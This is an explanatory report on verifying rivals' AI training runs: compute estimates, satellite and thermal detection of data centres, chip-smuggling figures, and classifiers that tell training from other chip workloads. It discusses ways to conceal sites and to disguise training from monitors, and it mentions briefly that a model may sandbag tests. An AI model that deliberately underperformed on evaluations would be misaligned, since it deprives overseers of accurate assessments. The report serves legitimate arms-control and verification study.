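# Detecting a rival's AI training runs and judging what the resulting models can do

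## Two questions about a rival's AI programme

Governments that follow foreign work on artificial intelligence (AI) want to know whether a rival has carried out a large training run and what the resulting model can do. A training run is the computation, often lasting weeks or months, that produces an AI model or substantially changes one. A large run uses buildings, chips and electricity, and an outsider may be able to see some of that. The model's abilities are harder to see. Two runs can use the same number of chips and the same amount of power but produce models with quite different abilities, so a state may be nearly certain that its rival carried out a large run and still have little idea what the model can do. A state can also put a rival's published model through hundreds of tests without learning where the rival trained it or on how many chips.

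Interest in the subject comes partly from ordinary intelligence work and partly from arms control. States may one day want to limit AI development by agreement, and Wasil, Reed and colleagues argue in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that states are much more likely to accept rules if they can check compliance.

### How developers make a model

Current general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of simple, connected calculating units arranged in layers. The weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Training finds these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly after mistakes. The weights and the code that runs them make up the model, and anyone who copies the file of weights has the main product of the training run. If the developer lets anyone download and run that file, the model is called open-weight.

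The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pretraining, the model learns broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training consists of further rounds of training that usually use less computation and shape the model for particular uses and skills, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. The developer then combines the model with other software, such as filters or web search, and releases the result or keeps it for internal use. Running the finished model to produce answers or actions is called inference.

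The balance between these stages matters to outside observers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs. A developer can also use distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation relies on an existing model, so it cannot directly advance the state of the art, but it can bring a follower closer to the leaders with far less computation than they used.

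### Capability and usual behaviour

Capability means what a model can do with the best available prompting, tools, budget and further training, even if it doesn't usually do it. This is broader than the everyday meaning, since a model that declines a task, or fails at it because of a fixable habit, may still have the capability.

The theory of psychological testing offers a way to make the distinction exact. In the standard model that Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from, a capability is a hidden quantity θ, a task has difficulty b, and the chance of success is

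P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a sets how sharply the odds change as ability passes difficulty. At θ = b the chance is one half, and more ability never hurts. Propensities, meaning a model's systematic tendencies to behave in certain ways, do not follow that curve: either too much or too little of a tendency, such as risk aversion, can spoil a result. One of their examples is a system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate, which is likely to do badly at persuasion. An examiner who looked only at its persuasion scores would put θ too low. In tests on six families of models, capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone.

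A rival can change a model's habits with a little more training, so an estimate based on those habits may soon be out of date. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, advised testers to start with some basic elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full capability, and then to judge which of the remaining failures more effort would easily fix. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sets a higher bar for open-weight models and calls for an estimate of what a well-resourced actor, which a government programme surely is, could extract by fine-tuning. A model may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test.

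### The arithmetic of a training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, set out two ways to estimate it. Someone who knows the model's design can use

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (essentially the weights) active at each step and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut text. The six comes from a simple count. Passing one token forward through the network costs about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, costs about twice as much again, hence four. The rule leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, but the loss is usually small. For Llama 3.1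 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, against 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

An outsider who knows the hardware better than the model can use the other formula:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical peak speed that the chips reach. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models. It falls short of 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. Recent large training runs last two to four months.

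Take 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip so widespread that analysts express other stocks of AI hardware in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same computing power. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists a standard unit of 256 H100s at about 253 × 10^15 operations a second, which is just under 10^15 per chip. At 40% utilisation for 90 days:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

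That is about thirty times the 10^25 FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model may pose systemic risk. Like other compute thresholds in *Beyond Training* (2026), this one does not count compute used for inference.

An observer who knows only the number of chips must guess their utilisation, the length of the run and the numerical format. With the same chips, 20% utilisation for 60 days gives 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and 60% for 120 days gives 6.2 × 10^26. Chips also typically run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Even developers' own figures depend on such assumptions. *Thomson* (2026) reports 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for one model, using utilisation measured in the training of a smaller one. Assuming 30% utilisation instead would have given less than half as much.

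Even so, compute can be estimated more reliably than other quantities in this field. Erben and colleagues note that the two formulas agree to within a factor of two when analysts have most of the inputs. But analysts can't infer the model's size or the quality of its training data from total compute alone. By the parameter rule, 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP could train a model with one trillion active parameters on about 52 trillion tokens, or one with two trillion parameters on 26 trillion tokens.

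### From chips to use

An outside analyst has to start from a rival's chips and infer, in turn, the usable compute, the training run, the resulting model, its capability and its use, making an assumption at each step.

An observer who estimates usable compute from a chip count assumes that the count is right and that the chips are not sitting in a warehouse but have the power, cooling and network to work on one job. Sites that look too small may still matter, because several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They also caution against treating the habits of cost-conscious companies as limits on what a state could do, because a government with something to hide may accept a slower and more expensive method.

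Inferring a training run from usable compute assumes that the owner gave the machines to one big job. The same chips could have served customers or run hundreds of small experiments, so Erben and colleagues treat a cluster's compute budget only as an upper bound on the size of a run. In the example, those chips could have put 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP into a single model in 90 days at that utilisation, but the true figure might be a tenth of that, or zero.

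A training run yields a useful model only if it finishes and works. Developers abandon some branches of training, and the operations used on those branches contribute nothing to the final weights.

Inferring capability from a model is the least certain step. Scaling laws, fitted curves that relate a model's error or test score to its size, data or training compute, help somewhat if the rival's methods resemble those behind the curve. Later work on the model can also change its capabilities a great deal. Erben and colleagues cite a small model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as the original training. They think the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, although enough pretraining still seems necessary. The European Commission similarly calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for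 generality and capabilities" in its guidelines, as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If compute is necessary but not sufficient, an observer can learn more from proof that a rival lacks it than from proof that the rival has plenty.

How a model is used depends on its owner's decisions, which the model's properties do not determine. A model good at finding flaws in software can help its owner repair systems or break into them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that outsiders know especially little about models that companies run only internally.

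Uncertainty compounds with each step of the inference. If each of the five steps had an independent 80% chance of being correct, the whole chain would hold about one time in three. But some evidence bears directly on later steps. A published model proves that some training run took place, even if satellites missed it, and a stolen copy of the weights proves that the model exists without any inference from chips.

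### Missed programmes and false alarms

An observer can miss a programme that exists or raise an alarm over one that does not. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. In its imagined example of a missed programme, intelligence agencies fail to notice that a rival has adopted a powerful new model architecture, which counting chips would not have revealed. The essay also discusses a real case, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, whose makers needed considerably less money and infrastructure than American developers had spent on leading models. Senior American officials said they were surprised. That looks more like a misjudgement of capability than of hardware, and a state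 can make the first mistake even when it has correctly assessed the training run.

Making a detection method more sensitive usually reduces missed violations but increases false alarms. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that the method wrongly flags. Even when this rate is low, most alarms can be false if violations are rare. Suppose that two of 200 large data centres hide a forbidden run, and that a method catches 90% of violators with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It will probably flag both violators and about ten innocent sites, so only about one alarm in six is real. The false alarms are a nuisance if inspectors can visit all twelve sites, but if the planned response is sabotage, they are a reason not to act on the method alone.

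Timing also matters. Wasil and colleagues want a warning to come before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. With training runs of two to four months, an accurate report in the fifth month may still come too late to stop anything.

### Where the observer stands

A state can watch a rival without its help through national technical means, which are the state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection. These can detect the heat of a large computing site or the construction of its cooling plant. Wasil and colleagues extend the term to customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers, though an employee's testimony can reveal different facts from a thermal image. They judge such means useful for finding large infrastructure but limited against violations in software or determined concealment. A rival might hide its work by building underground, pumping waste heat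 into a lake, or spreading it over several sites. A simpler form of unilateral observation is to download a rival's open-weight model, or pay for access to a closed one, and test it.

Inspectors can learn more if the rival consents to measurement. They may count chips, read activity logs or attach instruments to the machines, and new chips could have reporting functions built in. But the rival still controls the premises and can hide hardware or doctor the logs. It may also consent to tests of an unreleased model. Scher and Thiergart note that the parties must then make sure that they are testing the right model, that neither side's secrets leak, and that the test measures what they care about.

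Inside access means access to the programme's people, documents, code or weights through a defector, a leak, a theft or an invitation. Without inside access or the owner's consent, an outsider can say little about the capability of an unreleased model. But a source knows about only one team or one month of the programme, and may be mistaken or planted.

### Limits on inputs and limits on capabilities

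In an arms-limitation agreement, states accept limits on the weapons or militarily important technology they may build, hold, test or use. Scher and Thiergart define verification as the processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is keeping the rules, typically by detecting violations.

In AI, a limit can apply to inputs, such as the number of chips at a site or the compute used in a single run. It can also apply to capabilities, for example by forbidding any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, however little compute went into it. To check a limit on inputs, the parties need only the early part of the chain, where the evidence is physical, but inputs are a less direct measure of danger. Scher and Thiergart treat the size of a pretraining run as a rough proxy for danger, chosen partly because it is easier to work with, and a developer with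 better algorithms could build a dangerous model while staying under the cap.

A limit on capabilities addresses the danger directly, but it needs a test that both sides trust, and Scher and Thiergart consider the science of such tests still immature. Test results alone may not be enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a model that proves open to malicious use, either because its developer trained the safeguards away or because they were never good enough. To tell whether the developer had broken the agreement or had failed to make the model safe, the other party would need the model's training history as well as its behaviour.

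## Counting chips, sites and megawatts from a distance

An outsider can check the early steps toward a training run, such as acquiring chips and building a data center, without asking the rival. A hundred thousand H100s need a large building with power and cooling equipment, much of which stands outdoors. Buying and shipping the chips also leaves records in invoices, customs entries and company accounts.

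### What satellite images show

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation compiles its public database of AI data centres, lists three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on top, placed around the building or on its roof; rows of backup diesel generators along its sides; and a nearby electrical substation. In China, a plain rectangular building often covers the substation, leaving only the cables visible. Analysts need images with pixels of about 50 centimetres or less to recognise these features, and 30 centimetres to count the fans. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, are detailed enough to show when land was cleared and roofs went up.

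Images reveal most during construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of two sites with what their owners announced. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. But a picture from 3 April shows bare ground where part of the foundations should have been, and in August the steel was still only nearing completion. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines, while the company had permits for 15. A foreign state could hardly fly an aeroplane over a rival's territory to take such photographs, but the Federation thinks satellite images would have worked as well.

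Finding an unknown site is harder than studying a known one. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably pick out even very large data centres from scratch, because the buildings may look too ordinary. Epoch AI usually starts from a news report, a company announcement or a social media post before turning to the images. It estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of those sites are in the United States, where many local governments put building and air-quality permits online. Some designs also lack obvious external fans, which are the main clue. A standard Amazon Web Services building is one example, and it can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

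### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses ends up as heat, so cooling equipment is a guide to power. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted curves that relate a unit's capacity to its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

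where IT power is the draw of the computing equipment and the overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model gives 210.5 MW of cooling, and the water flow stated in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure.

In other cases, true capacity can be double or half the figure from Epoch AI's model, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI reckons that 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it tuned the model on reference sites, so errors at an unfamiliar foreign site may well be larger. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Combining several sources gives a better estimate than using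 one. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

The next formula turns power into chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment around the AI chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with servers and network. Multiplying the 70 MW by Epoch AI's combined overhead of 1.74, which is taken from a newer Nvidia server, gives 122 MW. Roughly 130 MW, or 1.3 kW per chip, is a fair working figure. An observer who estimates a site's power draw at 130 MW, give or take a factor of 1.4, can therefore conclude that the site holds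 between 71,000 and 140,000 H100s.

That holds only if the chips are H100s. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power but the computing power of only about 81,000 H100s, because it runs on Huawei's less efficient Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts the whole Omaha site at 237 MW and 199,000 H100-equivalents, and projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents in 2028 as newer chips arrive. At Horinger's ratio, 130 MW supports 62,000 H100-equivalents. At Omaha's present ratio it supports 109,000, and at the projected one almost 300,000. Not knowing which chips are inside can therefore cause a larger error than miscounting the fans.

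### Heat and electricity

Thermal images can help show whether the machines are on, which is hard to tell from ordinary photographs. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal footage from drones to establish when a site has started work, but a drone needs access to the airspace. Thermal images from satellites have had low resolution. A building for 10,000 H100s covers about 2,000 square metres, a fifth of a single thermal pixel from Landsat-8. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched on 30 March 2026, has 3.5-metre pixels, so the same building would fill about 160 of them. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful detail at that resolution, including the warmth of roofs, chillers and substations, but it lists the work as future research and gives no margin of error for power estimates made this way.

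Water can hide heat, and Teague and colleagues worked out how much. The warming of the water above a submerged site is approximately

ΔT = P / (c × v × w × d)

where P is the waste heat, c the heat that a cubic metre of water absorbs per degree, v the speed of the current, w the width of the site and d the depth over which the water mixes. With 200 MW of heat, a site 100 metres wide and mixing to ten metres, a current of 0.17 metres a second keeps the warming to 0.3°C, which natural variation conceals. Coastal currents are usually faster than that. In calm water the result is quite different. Even 150 MW spread over 300 metres would warm a still lake by 0.7°C, and by 2.4°C in summer when only the top layer mixes. A lake is therefore a much worse hiding place than a tidal strait.

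Electricity use is another sign that a site is running. Data centres draw power day and night with little variation, unlike most commercial buildings, but so do smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. An observer also needs the utility's records to see this pattern, and a site with its own generators may not appear in them.

Training leaves a more distinctive mark on a site's power demand. In a large run, the chips compute for a while and then exchange results, and none can begin the next step until the exchange is over, so the whole site's demand rises and falls. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes swings of tens to hundreds of megawatts per second when thousands of chips start, pause or recover at once. Slower fluctuations, repeating every one to ten seconds, fall in the range where generators in distant parts of a grid can swing against each other. *AI Data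 Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation named AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to force such oscillations. Simulations in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) indicate that these oscillations can build up across a wide area. A sensor far from the site might therefore, in principle, detect a large run, but a steelworks might produce a similar trace, and a data centre's operator can damp the fluctuations.

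Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, tried a related idea on a simulated grid with three data centres of 200 to 250 MW sharing one training job. Their index is

SI = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N)

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of power readings at N substations, the largest first. The index measures how much of the fluctuation follows a single common pattern. For three unrelated sites it should be one third, and for three in perfect step it is 1. A cooling cycle common to the sites was enough to lift the normal level to 0.52. The alarm caught 52% of the 102 time windows with synchronised load, at a false-alarm rate of 20.8%. Applied to the other 668 windows, that rate means about 139 false alarms against 53 true ones. The researchers also labelled the windows from correlations in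 the same power readings, so they tested whether the alarm finds synchronised load, which is a looser target than training. And the method needs readings every second from inside the utility, which a foreign service would have to steal or negotiate for.

### Paper trails and national totals

Analysts can use customs and company records to count chips without knowing which buildings they end up in. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's catalogue of the company's sites listed equipment equal to about 86,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how many chips have been smuggled into China despite American export controls, takes this gap of 50,000 from press reports. Nobody has shown that the missing chips went to China, so the estimate allows for the possibility that none did.

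Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. One started with allegations from indictments and journalism, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch discounted these for false reports and chips that never arrived, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. It used a median detection rate of about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% (one of its notes gives 10% to 60%). This guess affects the estimate more than any other input. If 100,000 smuggled chips have been detected, the true total is a million at a detection rate of 10% and 125,000 at 80%. The median estimate from this method is 530,000.

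For its resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market in 2024 (between 38 and 150) by each vendor's yearly sales (roughly 200 to 12,000 chips), then added an allowance for buyers who avoid vendors. The median was 700,000. Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two distributions to get its headline figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It acknowledges that averaging narrows the range. Some of the same shipments probably also appear in both estimates, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger.

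For the whole of China's computing power there is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a pair of articles from a newsletter on Chinese technology. In the first, Aqib Zakaria counted supply:

| Source of computing power | Median (H100-equivalents) | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Company filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Indictments, journalism, simulation |
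| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports, assumed chip performance |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Tenders, reports on foreign sites, simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The low end of the range for the total is almost exactly the sum of the four components' low ends, and the high end is almost exactly the sum of their high ends. The range would be narrower if the four errors were independent. News can also change the estimate for a component abruptly. Reports that staff at the server maker Supermicro had diverted billions of dollars' worth of chips raised the median estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

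Nick Corvino's companion article for ChinaTalk estimates the size of China's chip fleet from demand. He estimated that serving China's AI users keeps 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Deployed chips work about 55% of the time, so he put the stock needed for inference at 431,000. For training, he started with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raised the figure by half for likely under-reporting and extended it to other developers. This gave 298 million chip-hours a year, or a dedicated pool of 128,000 chips. Inference and training together need 558,000 chips. He then assumed that only 20% of China's whole fleet is at work at any moment, which implies a fleet of 2.8 million. Assuming 10% gives 5.6 million, and assuming 30% gives 1.9 million.

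The two writers compared notes only after they had finished, and ChinaTalk took the match as a sign that it was on the right track, but the match is weaker support than it looks. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, yet applies it to a stock that already includes idle chips. His figures imply that about 271,000 chips are in use at an average moment, 237,000 for inference and 34,000 for training. Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives 1.4 million, half his published answer.

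How much this matters depends on the verifier's question. It matters little if the question is whether China has the hardware for a large training run, because even 1.4 million is fourteen times the 100,000 chips in the earlier example. But the estimate is much less useful for checking a declaration. If China declared 2.5 million H100-equivalents and hid another 100,000, the hidden cluster would be 4% of the declared stock. Zakaria's range is 3 million wide, so an honest declaration and a false one would fit it equally well. Even his best-documented component, legal purchases, ranges from 14% below the median to 24% above it.

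### How large a hidden site could be

National totals can't expose a hidden cluster, so a verifier also has to search for the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, examines how the chances of finding a site change as it gets smaller. The table is based on their analysis of sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling visible from above | What else looks similar | Detection |
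|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Very large plant | Few other buildings | Satellites work |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on so small a building | 335–1,325 data centres above 10 MW, plus heavy industry | Mostly works |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Much harder |
| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning; fits in a 12-metre container | Millions of commercial premises | Not feasible from outside |

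The cutoff at 10,000 rests largely on one open-research classifier, by Joshua Clymer, which identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Four misses are weak evidence for a limit, as the two researchers acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better than open research. Testing on known data centres also doesn't show how many factories such a classifier would wrongly flag in a search of a whole country.

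Deliberate concealment raises the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the larger size difficult to conceal. Teague and colleagues examined whether 100,000 could be hidden on the seabed. Power and cooling are feasible there, but a large run needs constant repairs. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures grow in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour, and no technician could enter the sealed capsules to make repairs. Construction would also be conspicuous, because only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues think a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building would suit a violator better.

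Koopmanschap and Barten also use production figures to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. (The unit is probably H100-equivalents, since ChinaTalk quotes Epoch AI's world total that way.) Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million have smaller or unknown owners. The researchers expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, which they take as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

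The limit is generous, since a million H100s could carry out a run ten times as large as the one in the earlier example. It is also unreliable, because it holds only if chips with a known owner are where that owner says they are. Megaspeed's 50,000 chips had a known owner. A government could also move lawfully bought chips into a secret site without increasing the count of untraced chips.

### Tracking chips or searching for sites

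Scher and Thiergart argue that verifiers would do better to track chips from the factory than to look for undeclared data centres, partly because small sites escape detection. Each of the 5,000-chip clusters that worry them would draw only about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes. Most data centres hold no AI chips, so inspectors who searched data centres would spend much of their time in the wrong ones. Chip production, by contrast, passes through fewer than 20 advanced factories.

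The evidence supports tracking chips from the factory, at least for new chips. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors registered every chip at the factory and followed it to a declared building, a secret site could obtain new chips only by theft or diversion. Koopmanschap and Barten also find that this approach remains more effective than searching for hidden sites when smaller amounts of computing power matter. Current coverage roughly supports this. Open research has linked about 78% of the world's AI chips to an owner, while Epoch AI's catalogue of sites covers 46% of computing capacity.

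But both of those figures come from open research, and Scher and Thiergart's scheme depends on registers and inspections that the rival would have to accept. A state acting alone has to trace chips through filings, leaks and court cases, and for smuggled chips the highest estimate in the resulting range is more than five times the lowest. Chinese-made chips are also a problem because the rival controls the factories and the sales records. For a large site they have already found, analysts can make a much tighter estimate from its fans and transformers.

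Even under an agreement, chip tracking is weakest for existing chips, because millions left the factory before any register existed. Megaspeed's shortfall came to light because the number of chips imported could be compared with the equipment on the premises. So Scher and Thiergart are probably right about chips made after monitoring begins, but to account for existing chips, a verifier also needs to search for sites.

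### What a working site may be doing

An observer can find a site, estimate its power and see from its heat that it is running, but still not know what the site is being used for. It may not even be AI. Once a data centre is complete, the only visible activity may be cars in the car park, which show only that staff are present. Contracts between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret, so Epoch AI frequently can't tell who uses a site it has measured, or how much of it they use.

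Capacity may also sit idle. ChinaTalk described a surplus in China in early 2025, after many companies that rushed to build large models in 2023 stopped training new ones. Some of the country's advertised 10,000-chip clusters were "fake" or "pseudo".

Even a busy chip is probably not training a model, since Corvino's figures imply that training occupies about one in eight of the Chinese AI chips in use at an average moment. Training is more likely on a large, tightly connected cluster of the best chips, which is what a developer would choose for a big run. But such a cluster can also serve customers, and Corvino assumes that training clusters spend only about four months of the year on training. Inspectors would need measurements from inside the site, from meters on the power cables or on the chips themselves, to tell when a cluster is training.

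## Telling training from other work by physical measurement

Inspectors who get a sensor into a working site can try workload classification, which means inferring from measurements whether the chips are training a model, running one or doing something else. Their best clue is timing, because a large training run repeats the same few actions in step across thousands of chips.

### Why training has a beat

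During a large training run, a site's power demand rises and falls with each training step, because the chips draw close to full power while they compute and less while they exchange results. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) describes this power draw as a square wave that repeats once per step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* in which a step takes between 0.7 and 2 seconds, computation fills 55% to 80% of the step, and the draw falls by about 30% during the exchange.

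Inference lacks this regular rhythm because a server that answers users takes on new requests and drops finished ones at every step. Its workload keeps changing, so no single frequency stands out. New prompts add short bursts of power at irregular times. Inference may also run on smaller groups of synchronised servers, which makes the power swings smaller, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

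At least one electricity company has recorded a beat of this kind on a real grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reports that a year of measurements at Dominion, in Virginia, showed data-centre demand rising and falling about once every two and a half seconds. The swings at first looked like grid instability, but they came from the data centres' workload. This alone does not show that the workload was training.

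Sensors pick up less detail the farther they are from the chip. A chip can change its power draw within microseconds, but its power supply smooths the change, and Cheerla puts the fastest ramp for a whole site at roughly 50 milliseconds. A probe beside the chip therefore records fine detail about one machine, while a meter at the site's entrance records only slower changes in the combined power draw of all the machines.

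### Readings from the chip itself

Nvidia's chips already report how busy they are. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine such readings every second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They covered 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Almost half of the training runs were disguised. The readings reveal nothing about the model's weights or data, which matters to an owner who wants to keep them secret.

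The classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of non-training cases. If that rate held for every 30-second stretch of readings, a chip that did no training would be flagged about 88 times a day, so a working monitor would have to combine many stretches before raising an alarm. The method carried over to new hardware. Accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99% when the researchers tested the classifier on a chip model they had left out of its examples.

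The two researchers then played both sides for five rounds, inventing disguises for training and retraining the classifier to recognise them. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it caught every case. Its accuracy on unfamiliar disguises averaged 95.2%, but fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest ones, which were designed with knowledge of an earlier classifier's inner workings. Disguised training was much easier to detect when it was spread over several chips, with at least 99.6% caught. This is encouraging for detecting large runs, but the largest machine in the study had eight chips.

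A more serious weakness is that the machine's owner controls the software that the readings pass through. A rival government could return invented numbers, and no improvement to the classifier would help. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their result holds only with tamper-proof readings, a signed channel to the verifier and protected monitoring software, a combination that chips don't yet offer. The method is better suited to a cloud company that owns the machines and wants to know what a customer is doing with them. That case matters because, by Zakaria's estimate for ChinaTalk, about a million H100-equivalents of China's computing power are abroad, where Chinese developers use them remotely.

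### A probe on the power cable

A verifier can avoid relying on the owner's software by measuring electric current directly. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200. The coil picks up the current's changing magnetic field, and they sampled its signal ten million times a second. Their 930 ordinary five-second recordings covered 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

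A classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training examples. The clearest sign of training was a dip in current when the chip updated the weights. Memory speed limits that operation, which leaves the processor relatively inactive. Cutting the very high sampling rate by a factor of 256 barely changed the result.

Another 680 recordings contained four kinds of disguised training. When the classifier was trained without examples of the disguise being tested, it still caught at least 99% of cases for three of the four kinds. For the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks for the dip raised this to at least 98%, but the researchers wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the method would catch a new one. The disguises also cut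 training speed by between 28% and 69%.

All of this evidence comes from a single chip, and every training recording contained at least one complete update. A later test suggests that the classifier may not work reliably on other chips and set-ups. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied two published versions of it to new recordings from an H200 with a somewhat different set-up. The version trained on disguises caught all three hidden runs, but it also mistook every sample of a common inference task, reading prompts, for training. The version trained without disguises flagged only 2.4% of those inference samples but missed one hidden run completely. A verifier could not have known beforehand which of these results to expect.

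### Comparing the work with a declaration

In Kimpson's own method, the owner declares what the chip will do, the verifier records the chip doing it, and a program learns what those recordings look like and then flags anything different. The program needs no examples of training. An evader has to imitate the specific work that was declared, which is harder than avoiding looking like training.

He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 while it ran a small model with 168 million parameters. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. He used some recordings to set the program's baseline and others to set the threshold above which it flags a five-second stretch. The program raised an alarm when three of five successive stretches crossed the threshold.

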